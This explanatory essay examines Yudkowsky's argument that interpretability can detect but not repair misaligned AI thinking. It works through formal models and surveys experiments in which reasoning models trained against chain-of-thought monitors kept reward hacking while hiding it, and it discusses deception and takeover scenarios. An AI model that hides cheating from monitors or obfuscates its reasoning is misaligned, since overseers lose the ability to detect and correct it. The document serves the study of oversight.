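# Yudkowsky's claim that interpretability can reveal misaligned thoughts but not fix them

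## What Yudkowsky claimed, and where

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for some two decades that an AI much smarter than people would, by default, kill them. Part of his argument concerns interpretability, the attempt to work out from a neural network's internal numbers what it is computing. Yudkowsky holds that seeing an AI plan something harmful does not tell its makers how to build one that won't. He adds that if they train the AI until the harmful plan no longer shows, they partly teach it to hide the plan. His wording of these claims has varied since 2021, and some versions are stronger than others.

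### What there is to read inside a model

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed. When text comes in, the model processes it through many layers of multiplication and addition using these weights. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input and contain whatever the model computes on the way to an answer.

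Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from more or less random ones and uses a formula, the loss, to score how far the model's output falls from the output its makers want. Calculus gives the slope of the loss L for each weight w, and the training program moves the weight a small step (of size η) downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

This is gradient descent, and training a large model takes a huge number of such steps. The procedure involves no understanding of why a weight should change. Each step adjusts the weights to lower the loss, regardless of how else that affects the model's reasoning, and much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on this.

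A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To detect lying, for example, they run the model on a few thousand honest and dishonest examples, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that is high on the dishonest examples. They can then use the probe to score new text. The probe detects whatever went along with dishonesty in the examples, which may not be dishonesty itself.

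The chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, and anyone can read it without special tools. But it is output, like the answer, and the computation that picks each word happens in the activations. A model can reach a conclusion without writing down the steps, or write down steps that had little to do with the conclusion. The activations contain all of the computation, but they aren't in a human language. A detector here is anything that reads either the chain of thought or the activations and flags misaligned thought, meaning internal reasoning aimed at something the model's makers would reject.

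### The chat of September 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions in a chatroom from a group of mostly anonymous invitees. The transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, came out that November. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human thinking.) The language model everyone had in mind was GPT-3, which by default answered without a chain of thought that could be inspected.

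When asked how he felt about the growth of the AI safety field, Yudkowsky said he felt very grim and discussed several researchers by name. He predicted that Chris Olah, one of the founders of modern interpretability research, would get "far too little done far too late". He imagined the builders of a dangerous AGI looking at an interesting visualised pattern from layer 47 when they needed to know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them. He also called Olah exceptional for at least working on a path to something important.

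That complaint is about timing. It doesn't imply that a working interpretability tool would be useless, and if anything it identifies the question such a tool should be used to answer. Yudkowsky expressed doubts about usefulness elsewhere in the chat. One participant proposed scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people vet work that they could not vet alone. Yudkowsky answered that he had never seen a plausible account of how thoughts that humans can check add up to powerful outputs that humans can't check but can still trust. He asked how anyone would get from looking at the floating-point numbers to a trustworthy design for molecular machinery, his usual example of a job that would need a superhuman AI. He was more explicit with Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wanted to run only systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. Yudkowsky granted that good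 thinking does not in principle require bad thinking. But he thought that machinery general enough to produce a lot of good thinking also produces bad thinking, especially with more computing power, and he said that he did not have the insight needed to get only the good kind.

The best-developed passage in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* argues that a patch trained into a weak AGI is unlikely to hold once the AGI is scaled up. Yudkowsky's example is a young AGI trained to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts, then scaled up with no further training. He thinks the bigger version would very likely notice that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, because the general machinery that makes it good at sums extends to new cases better than the special exception does. He applies the same reasoning to manipulation. Developers working in weak domains,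 where the AGI can't fool them, use gradient descent to stop it from producing outputs that people can recognise and label as manipulative. When they scale it up, its general machinery models human beings, searches for actions that get results, and arrives at manipulation that people can't recognise, which the earlier patch doesn't cover. The developers can't label the new output as bad and train again, because that output has already killed them.

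One of the anonymous participants reasonably objected that whether a patch survives depends on how deep it goes. A surface patch might well fail, the participant argued, but a system useful enough to solve hard problems would already have needed deep patches, and a system that seemed to follow human values would be unlikely to switch suddenly at some level of power without earlier signs. Yudkowsky replied that manipulating people is a convergent instrumental strategy, a step that helps with nearly any goal, and that suppressing such strategies at a safe, dumb level won't keep them out at a smart one. At very smart levels, "hide what you are doing" becomes a convergent strategy too. He did not really answer the point about depth. He predicted that the patch will be shallower than the machinery underneath it, but that is the premise in dispute, and an example from arithmetic illustrates it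 without establishing it.

In this passage, the humans inspect the AI's outputs and label actions as manipulative, without a probe or any other view of its thoughts. The AI hides because it is a clever planner and works out that being caught would interfere with its plans. This differs from training that rewards hiding in a system that never planned to hide. The transcript does not contain the compact argument about detectors for which people now cite Yudkowsky.

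He did make that argument the same month, though, in an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn about the phases an AI might pass through before turning on its operators. MIRI published it in a series of conversations that were deliberately left almost unedited. Yudkowsky first sketched a long route to hidden thoughts, in which the AI has to become imaginative, then far-sighted, then work out that people are watching what it does, and finally work out that they are reading its mind. Then he described a much shorter route, in which the developers find a way to detect bad thoughts and apply gradient descent against them. He suspected that what the model learns from this generalises shallowly, while the rest of its training goes on building deep general planning. By the time the system can do something dangerous, training has removed the thoughts that would have given a warning and left the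 ones that nobody can detect. He also predicted that the operators would see the plotting disappear and congratulate themselves on the fix.

Yudkowsky had stated the idea by September 2021, in a comment far into a long log, and he hedged it with "I suspect."

### Three items in *AGI Ruin*

The version of the claim that people quote comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of his reasons for pessimism. Items 25 to 27 open its section on interpretability.

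In item 25, Yudkowsky repeats the complaint about Olah's field more generally. He says that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a layer directs its attention don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

In item 26, Yudkowsky supposes that developers can read the system, which he denies in item 25, and that they find it planning to kill everyone while it is still too weak to do so. He says this would only let humanity die with more dignity. In his example, DeepMind refuses to run the system and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later. He argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not let anyone build a high-strength system that isn't.

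That item combines three ideas. It assumes that a less careful developer is always a couple of years behind. It says that finding misalignment doesn't fix it. And by moving from a medium-strength system to a high-strength one, it suggests that even a fix for the first might not work for the second. A reader could accept any one of these and reject the others. For instance, if governments could make every developer stop because of what an interpretability team found, the warning would be very useful even if nobody knew how to fix the system.

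In item 27, Yudkowsky argues that when developers explicitly optimise against a detector of unaligned thoughts, they are partially optimising for more aligned thoughts and partially for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He adds, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

In item 27, Yudkowsky applies the word "partially" to both effects of such training, removing bad thinking and hiding it. He does not say that the training mainly teaches hiding, and he gives no ratio. His sentence is compatible with a training run that removes nearly all of the bad thinking and hides a little of it, or the reverse. The slogan drops the qualifier, and on its own it sounds like a flat prohibition. A fair test of Yudkowsky's claim would use the hedged sentence and measure how much of each effect a given method produces.

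Other items in *AGI Ruin* give the reasons. In item 17, Yudkowsky argues that developers can train on outward behaviour but have no general method for putting a chosen property inside a system or verifying that it is there, so seeing a fault doesn't let them fix it. Items 12 to 14 expand on the point about patches from the 2021 chat. A problem may not appear in a weak system, or it may return after a first patch has suppressed it. An AI first seriously considers overpowering its programmers when it is able to do so. Yudkowsky expects that training against a toy imitation of that situation would produce local patches without much coherence, which a superintelligence would almost certainly break.

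In item 21, Yudkowsky explains why he expects skills to generalize further than patches. He argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that happens to agree with the loss on every training example and diverges everywhere else, because that goal causes no failures during training. He summarizes this as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His evidence is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. He admits that this is a single case, but thinks it should outweigh comparisons with things that never became generally intelligent.

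He also limits the claim, saying in the preamble that none of this is impossible in principle. In his view, people would find out which methods work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they can't retry after the first serious failure. A detector that works on weak systems gives researchers more retries, because they can try a training method, look inside the system, discard the method if they find misaligned thoughts, and try another. Yudkowsky can accept that and still object that all these retries happen on weak systems.

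Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, made their wider case to the general public in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Taking the claim apart

"Interpretability can reveal misaligned thoughts but not fix them" runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

- **Claim A:** detection does not supply a repair. Developers who can see a misaligned thought do not thereby know how to build a system without it.
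- **Claim B:** training against a detector selects for concealment. Some of the drop in the detector's score comes from misaligned thinking that carries on unflagged.
- **Claim C:** a repair made in a weak system breaks in a stronger one.

Taken alone, claim A is close to a truism, and the obvious reply is that developers can fix what they detect by adding the detector's score to the loss and using gradient descent to lower it. Claim B is Yudkowsky's response to that reply. If claim B were false, or true only to a trivial degree, claim A would lose most of its practical force, because every good detector would also provide a fix. Claim C covers the case where the training works and an independent check confirms that the bad thinking is gone. Yudkowsky's answer is that it is gone only from that system.

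Researchers can test claim B fairly directly by training a model against one detector, then looking for the unwanted thinking with a second detector that played no part in the training. Claim C is much harder to test because it concerns a system that doesn't exist yet. The closest available test is to repair a smaller or less trained model, add capability, and see whether the repair lasts. If it did, that would count against Yudkowsky without settling the matter, since he could always say that the dangerous threshold lies at a higher level of capability. This makes claim C the hardest of the three to refute, which doesn't count in its favour.

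### What has changed on the "reveal" side

In 2021 Yudkowsky expected to face a dangerous system without knowing how to read its thoughts. Researchers have since made progress on reading models' thoughts. Reasoning models now write out a chain of thought in plain language, though it may be incomplete. In May 2026 Anthropic, the AI company Olah helped found, tried to read the activations themselves with what it calls Natural Language Autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed form, which here is language. If a sentence is enough to rebuild the activations, it must carry much of their information, but the model may not use the words as a reader would understand them.

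Progress of this kind bears most on item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky predicted that a model's thoughts would very likely be too alien to translate well into human terms, even if people could see past the numbers. Each translation that matches the model's later behavior is evidence against that prediction, and against the "too late" in his verdict on Olah. Better tools for reading models don't affect his arguments in items 26 and 27, because he already assumes in item 26 that developers can read the system, and in item 27 that they have a detector worth training against. Such tools do make it much more tempting to train against a detector, which he warns about in item 27.

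## Why penalising bad thoughts may teach a model to hide them

Suppose that developers do add a detector's score to the training loss. Let L_task be the ordinary loss, and let D be the detector's score, which is high when the detector flags misaligned thinking. The developers pick a weight λ and train on the sum:

L = L_task + λ · D

D can fall for two reasons. Write M for how often the model's reasoning is misaligned, and v for the chance that the detector flags such reasoning when it occurs. If we ignore false alarms, D is roughly M × v, and a small change in D is

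ΔD ≈ v · ΔM + M · Δv

The first term is repair, where misaligned thinking becomes rarer. The second is concealment, where misaligned thinking is as common as before but takes a form the detector misses. The loss contains only D, so a drop of 0.1 in D lowers the loss by the same amount whichever term it came from. This is what "partially" means in item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*.

In the same formula, the pressure to reduce M is proportional to v and the pressure to reduce v is proportional to M, so whichever falls first weakens the pressure on the other. If the misaligned thinking disappears early, there is nothing left to hide, but if the detector stops detecting it early, the penalty no longer reduces the thinking, however large λ is. Which happens depends on the rest of the loss and on the model's initial state.

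### Hiding without a plan to hide

A model can learn to hide bad thoughts without being a scheming planner like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat. Developers usually penalise written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose three attempts cheat. Two mention the cheating in their reasoning, and the third happens to be worded in a way that the detector passes. The third scores higher, so training makes attempts like it more common. After thousands of rounds, the model may cheat almost entirely in the third way without ever having computed anything about a detector.

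The essay *Truth and Advantage* gives an example similar to Yudkowsky's 2 + 2 = 5, in which an AI's makers don't want it to notice that the world is round. The AI works this out with trigonometry, without defying anyone, and its makers can't train trigonometry away without ruining its abilities. *Deep Deceptiveness* applies this to deception. It argues that it is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's goals, and that general-purpose reasoning can come to exploit this fact through steps that don't look deceptive individually. In such a model v would be low from the start, because no single thought deserves a flag. Both essays rely on imagined cases, so they explain how this could happen but don't show how often it does.

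### When cheating still pays

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests and loses λ if the detector flags its reasoning. On a hard problem it can write a correct solution 30% of the time, so honest attempts earn 0.3 on average. Cheating earns 1 − λ if the detector flags it and 1 if the detector misses it. With λ at 0.5, even flagged cheating earns more than honest work. With λ at 5, flagged cheating earns −4, but hidden cheating still beats honest work by 0.7. Raising the penalty doesn't change that gap. The gap would close if the tests were good enough to make cheating fail, or if the model could solve the problem honestly every time.

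Penalising bad thoughts may not always teach a model to hide them, because training can only reinforce attempts that the model actually makes. If hidden cheating is rare enough, the training may reach an honest solution first. OpenAI tested how well current reasoning models can control their chain of thought when asked, and found them surprisingly bad at it. The company inferred that they might also be bad at obfuscating their reasoning to evade a monitor. This is somewhat reassuring about models that would hide things deliberately, but less so about hiding that emerges by selection, which only requires some attempts to escape detection by luck.

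### One hundred models

How much any of this matters depends on the split between repair and concealment, and some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose a company has 100 models, of which 60 are aligned and 40 are misaligned. Its detector flags 30 of the misaligned ones and misses the other 10. The company trains the 30 against the detector until it flags none of them. In a share r of the 30 this removes the misaligned thinking, and in the rest it hides it. The number of misaligned models at the end is

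10 + 30 · (1 − r) = 40 − 30r

If r is one half, 25 models are still misaligned, and if r is 0.2, 34 are. In both cases, the detector flags none of them. In these terms, "training against a detector mainly teaches hiding" means that r is below one half. Yudkowsky's own hedged sentence is true for any r strictly between 0 and 1.

Unless r is zero, the training leaves the company with fewer misaligned models. But it can also make the absence of a flag weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Before training, the detector did not flag 70 models, and 10 of those, or one in seven, were misaligned. After training with r at one half, one in four unflagged models is misaligned. The proportion is no higher than before only if r is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. Training that repairs most of the 30 flagged models could therefore still leave the company worse informed than it was, and it could have discarded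 all 30 instead.

### What happened when researchers tried it

The paper people usually cite for claim B, that training against a detector selects for concealment, is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could earn the reward by getting around the tests instead of writing correct code. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating for short. A less capable language model, the monitor, read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. This caught cheating more effectively than monitoring actions alone, because the reasoning model often stated outright what it was about to do.

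The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, summarise the result as showing that such a penalty can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour. Claim B predicts this, though the word "faster" allows that some of the cheating may have stopped too.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model would write down its intention to cheat. When developers reward only the final result, the reasoning can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave. Once developers grade the reasoning as well, it comes under the same pressure to look good as the answers. Developers are strongly tempted to grade the reasoning because it is so informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating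 chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) repeats that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a smaller version of OpenAI's set-up. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, simple Python problems with two visible tests and a hidden third test to catch code that passed only those two. They had already fine-tuned the model lightly on examples of cheating so that it would try both cheating and honest solutions. When the reward included the monitor's verdict, cheating declined for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps. Then the model began producing reasoning that the monitor accepted, and it started cheating more again. In terms of the formula, M fell first, then v fell, and once v was low the task reward pushed M back up.

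A developer who stopped training at step 400 would have reported a success. Reading the model's reasoning at the end of training wouldn't have helped much either, because it looked more complete in the runs where the model had learned to fool the monitor. Anwar and colleagues had another language model rate how fully the reasoning explained the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 0.8 after training on the task reward alone and 1.7 after training that also used the monitor's verdict.

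Zhou and Tao come closest to measuring what a silent detector is worth. They also used Python problems, with one visible test, and trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their detectors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the usual way to cheat on these problems takes no working out. Each attempt's reward was

R = R_task − α · max(z, 0)

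where z is how far the attempt's suspicion score stood above the average for eight attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations. They trained six models this way, using two versions of the detector and three random seeds for each. In all six the median suspicion score at the end was exactly zero. Three of the models cheated in 9% to 16% of their attempts and the other three in 88% to 94%. With the same detector and the same settings, the random seed alone could decide which group a model ended up in.

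A model trained without the penalty cheated in 98% of attempts. With that as the baseline, r was about 0.9 in the best penalised run and about 0.05 in the worst. This estimate is crude because the three better models may just have been slower to start cheating, and training ended after 120 steps. Six runs of one small model are also too few to establish a typical r, but they show that r can vary enormously while the detector's reading stays at zero. Zhou and Tao found the difference only by running tests that weren't used in training.

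Later training may undo some of the concealment. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started from a model that had been trained against a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of that cheating. They had picked this model because it concealed so well, so the 1.4% is an extreme case rather than a typical one. They then trained it without any monitor, rewarding reasoning that made its output easier to predict and limiting how far the link between reasoning and output could shift. Cheating fell to 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4% of it, a large improvement that still left most of the cheating undetected.

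Penalties on reasoning also get into training by mistake. According to the 2026 post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the oversight signal in around 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident at the company. The post argues that this significantly lowers confidence that the model's reasoning would show an intent to misbehave. It's hard to say by how much. Exposure in 8% of episodes might have changed very little, but a clean-looking chain of thought can't confirm that, because the model may have learned to hide its intent.

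### How much of the hiding comes from the penalty

Some of the concealment in these experiments might have appeared without any penalty on thoughts. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour and did not depend on the reasoning. The models cheated 87% of the time on average, against 5% for copies trained on a correct reward, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward was higher for answers that exceeded it. The models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times too long.

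Anwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in two further tasks, one in maths and one in translating theorems into formal language. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply under the task reward alone, and dropped further when the monitor's verdict was added to the reward. Comparing training with and without the penalty is the right test of claim B because it isolates what the penalty adds. Such comparisons support the claim, but they also suggest that the penalty doesn't cause all of the hiding. Developers could keep their detector out of training entirely and still end up with reasoning that doesn't reveal the cheating.

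OpenAI's experiment and these later ones all left the reward for cheating in place, the condition under which hidden cheating is most rewarded. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhou and Tao describe, distinguished rewards on the reasoning that agree with the reward on the result, are unrelated to it, or conflict with it. When the two conflicted, the model could stop discussing unwanted behaviour but continue it. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't show what a penalty would do once developers had fixed the tests that rewarded cheating.

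Developers who know about a flaw in the tests can fix it, and then they have less need to penalise thoughts. They would most want the penalty for flaws they haven't found, where cheating is still rewarded. Yan and Hewitt argue that perfect checking is infeasible as training tasks become more complex, which would make OpenAI's set-up fairly realistic. But the flawed reward didn't determine the outcome by itself. When Anwar and colleagues kept the flawed reward and the monitor's verdict but added a reward for reasoning that was informative about the output, the model unlearned cheating on the Python problems and never started cheating on the maths. In the theorem task it cheated less but didn't stop. A penalty can evidently accompany a high or low r, depending on what else the training rewards.

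Korbak and colleagues warn that directly supervising a model's reasoning may make that reasoning less faithful. But they also think it plausible, though far from clear, that some ways of supervising reasoning could make models substantially better aligned, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange.

OpenAI's penalty applied to written reasoning, not to activations. A model can easily hide a thought from a reader of text by leaving it unwritten. But Korbak and colleagues point out that present language models have to use the chain of thought as working memory for long sequences of reasoning, so on a hard enough task some of the reasoning must appear there, even if a reader might not understand it. Leaving a thought unwritten doesn't hide it from a detector that reads activations. Training could still change the computation into a form the detector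 fails to recognise, but that is a different and possibly harder change to make, and under some conditions training against such detectors has produced honest models.

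## Reading a model's thoughts without training on them

A developer can use a working detector without adding its score to the loss. They can run it on a finished model and withhold the model if it is flagged. They can also use it to monitor deployed models or to help diagnose what went wrong in training. None of these uses directly rewards a model for escaping the detector, so they avoid most of the problem in claim B, that training against a detector selects for concealment. Claim A is still a problem, because catching a bad model only helps if the developer can then get a better one.

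### A second try

This idea is older than *AGI Ruin*. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote up what he took Olah, then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI, to believe. Olah's main hope was that developers would audit a model before deployment, using every interpretability tool they had. If it had learned a dangerous stand-in for what they wanted, they would throw it out and try again, which Hubinger called a mulligan. He added that this would work only if the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

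Olah's team wanted tools that catch problems reliably, and they tested theirs with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example by making it label any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Olah's list also included, further down, feeding the tools' findings back into training, much as teachers ask pupils to show their work. He and his coauthors had already warned in an earlier paper that a model trained to look right in their interface might learn to fool them. So Olah recognised the hazard years before Yudkowsky listed it as item 27, but he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what developers could still get from the tools.

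### Testing is different from training

Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical example of starting over when a model fails a test for misalignment. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned AI, and a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. Suppose also that a tiny change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails the test would produce a misaligned model that passes.

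If the developer penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects a model that passes to be aligned about 10% of the time, which is no better than having no test. The training just turns detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. He offers this as an intuition, since nobody can be sure what path gradient descent would take. If the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea, Bayes' rule gives

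P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

A developer who discards failing models draws models at random until one passes, so the one they keep is a random draw from the models that pass. Gradient descent instead pushes a failing model towards whichever passing version is easiest to reach, and we are assuming that a misaligned version that passes is very close by.

MacDermott argued against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector. Yudkowsky's item 26 leaves developers with much the same two options, and starting again with a different idea is a third.

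In the earlier example of 100 models, discarding the 30 flagged ones leaves 14.3% of the rest misaligned. Training against the detector does better only if r, the share of flagged models that it repairs, exceeds 0.857. Zhou and Tao's best run may have reached that, but their worst fell far short. Discarding also requires little extra training here, since a developer who trains one model at a time would need about 1.43 (1/0.7) training runs on average to get one that passes.

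Retrying takes many training runs when aligned models are rare. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average. MacDermott also concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, passing the test raises a model's chance of being aligned to only 2%. He suggests combining several independent detectors. Seven of them, each passing every aligned model and half of the misaligned ones, would raise the chance from 1% to about 56%, but the developer would discard about 55 models for each one it kept. Detectors that share blind spots would do worse.

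Repeated retries are also a weak form of selection. If the developer keeps drawing from the same pool of ideas, the odds that a passing model is aligned stay the same however many attempts it takes. But real developers drop the ideas that score badly and refine the ones that score well, so they could drift towards ideas whose faults the detector misses. MacDermott accepts this, but replies that in ordinary machine learning, overfitting from this kind of selection is much less of a problem than overfitting from training. This makes sense because selection conveys so little information. Choosing the best of eight models conveys at most three bits (log₂ 8) about what the detector scores well, whereas gradient descent uses the detector to adjust every weight at every step.

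*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a published reply to MacDermott, questions the sharp line between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, so developers always train on some and hold back others. What they hold back determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards and how much retraining costs them. This seems right, and it makes the advice easier to follow, since developers could train on some signals if they kept good ones for testing.

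### When every recipe fails

This arithmetic assumes that some ideas work. One commenter told MacDermott that the ideas' chances of success are probably correlated, so either alignment is fairly easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. MacDermott agreed that testing matters only when some but not all of the ideas work.

Suppose a recipe produces 100 misaligned models out of 100. The detector still catches three-quarters of misaligned models, so it flags 75 and misses 25. Every model that passes is misaligned. A developer who keeps retrying will need four runs on average to get a pass, and will then deploy a misaligned model. In this case, claim A does not depend on claim B.

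The developer can still learn from the failures by counting them. The same detector flagged 30% of models under the earlier recipe and 75% under this one. Dividing by its catch rate of 0.75 gives misalignment rates of 40% and 100%, which is a strong reason to abandon the second recipe. But this calculation requires a reliable catch rate, and researchers can mostly measure catch rates only on models they have deliberately made misaligned. Knowing that a recipe produces only misaligned models also doesn't show the developer how to find a better one.

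In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He objected that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot from toy versions of alignment failures, and thought researchers could even study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned. He granted that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build AGI, but said this affects the scientific problem less than the institutional one, which it makes vastly harder.

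This is a good answer to claim A, because a detector that shows which experiments failed helps a science make progress. It's a less complete answer to claim C, that a repair made in a weak system breaks in a stronger one. Christiano expects lessons from weak systems to carry over to some extent, but Yudkowsky expects the important ones not to.

Hubinger mostly sided with Yudkowsky on these points. When *AGI Ruin* came out, he complained that its ideas weren't new and listed items 25 to 27 among those that a research agenda of his own had already covered. He didn't dispute them, and he added that interpretability tools cannot in general select for models with a given behaviour. This follows from Rice's theorem, a computer science result which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. He allowed that developers might instead check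 for a feature of the mechanism that guarantees the behaviour. For instance, a programmer can't always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, but may be able to confirm that it has no means of deleting one.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, published a set of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*. He disputes item 21, where Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but does not address items 26 and 27. Turner thinks the way each person's brain turns rewards into values is a better comparison, since it resembles AI training more closely and has happened billions of times. He also argues that a system which acquires a value early and keeps it would steer its later training to preserve that value. He admits that this isn't an airtight safety argument. If he is right, claim C is too pessimistic, because a system repaired early enough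 might preserve the repair. By the same argument, it might also preserve a bad value that the detector missed.

### A diagnosis and a repair

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a fault that researchers located inside a model and then removed. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The OpenAI team compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Several features were related to misaligned characters, and one, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. It also predicted whether a model would show the behaviour.

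The team fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0% after 30 training steps, using 120 examples. They did not penalise the toxic persona feature during this training, so the feature could still serve as an independent check.

According to Hubinger, Olah's team was already working on this method of comparing activations, which researchers call model diffing, in 2019. The method clearly helped to explain the fault, but it's less clear that it led to the repair. The researchers had caused the misalignment themselves with bad data, and a developer might try good data without looking inside the model. The case counts against a pessimistic reading of claim A, on which a developer who finds misalignment has nothing useful to try. It doesn't show what a developer could do about misalignment that came from some unknown part of ordinary training, or that was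 much more deeply embedded.

### Whether developers will leave the detector alone

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, doubts that developers will show the restraint this approach needs. He predicted that once dangerous capabilities arrive, developers will optimise against their transparency tools, cause disaster some other way, or realise that they are in deep trouble and slow down a great deal. He would rather see hard limits on capabilities now. There is now some evidence on his prediction about how developers will behave.

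In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. It had earlier discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, and its published investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has had similar accidents, so companies can evidently adopt the rule and still break it by accident.

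Google has data on what can happen when training puts pressure on a model's thoughts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analysed a small training run that had done this and was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by a relative 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the thoughts, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The comparison run makes this good evidence for keeping the detector out of training.

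OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a system of gates that resembles MacDermott's proposal. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and another to reach the public. OpenAI evaluates the model's monitorability during training and before deployment, and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So Soares's prediction looks too pessimistic about the companies' stated policies, at least so far. But a developer can hold a model back without discarding it. If the developer keeps adjusting the same model until it passes, the process is somewhere between testing and training, and MacDermott's 50% no longer applies.

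### Detectors that get worse anyway

A detector may stop working even if it is kept out of training. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks, Turner and colleagues trained models against monitors that saw only the final output, and found that the models' reasoning could still become less revealing. They identified two ways this happens. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking thoughts as well. Second, each answer follows from the reasoning before it, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, and the reward for the answer then reinforces the reasoning too. Separating the reasoning from the answer during training reduced the problem.

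Improvements in capability can have a similar effect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study published in November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked at two rough proxies for how hard a model is to monitor: how well it solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Base models that were better at predicting text did better without written reasoning, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

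That is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 finding that further training after the initial stage tended to lower a model's control over its reasoning. *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, in Financial Express, reports that for chains of thought of roughly a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

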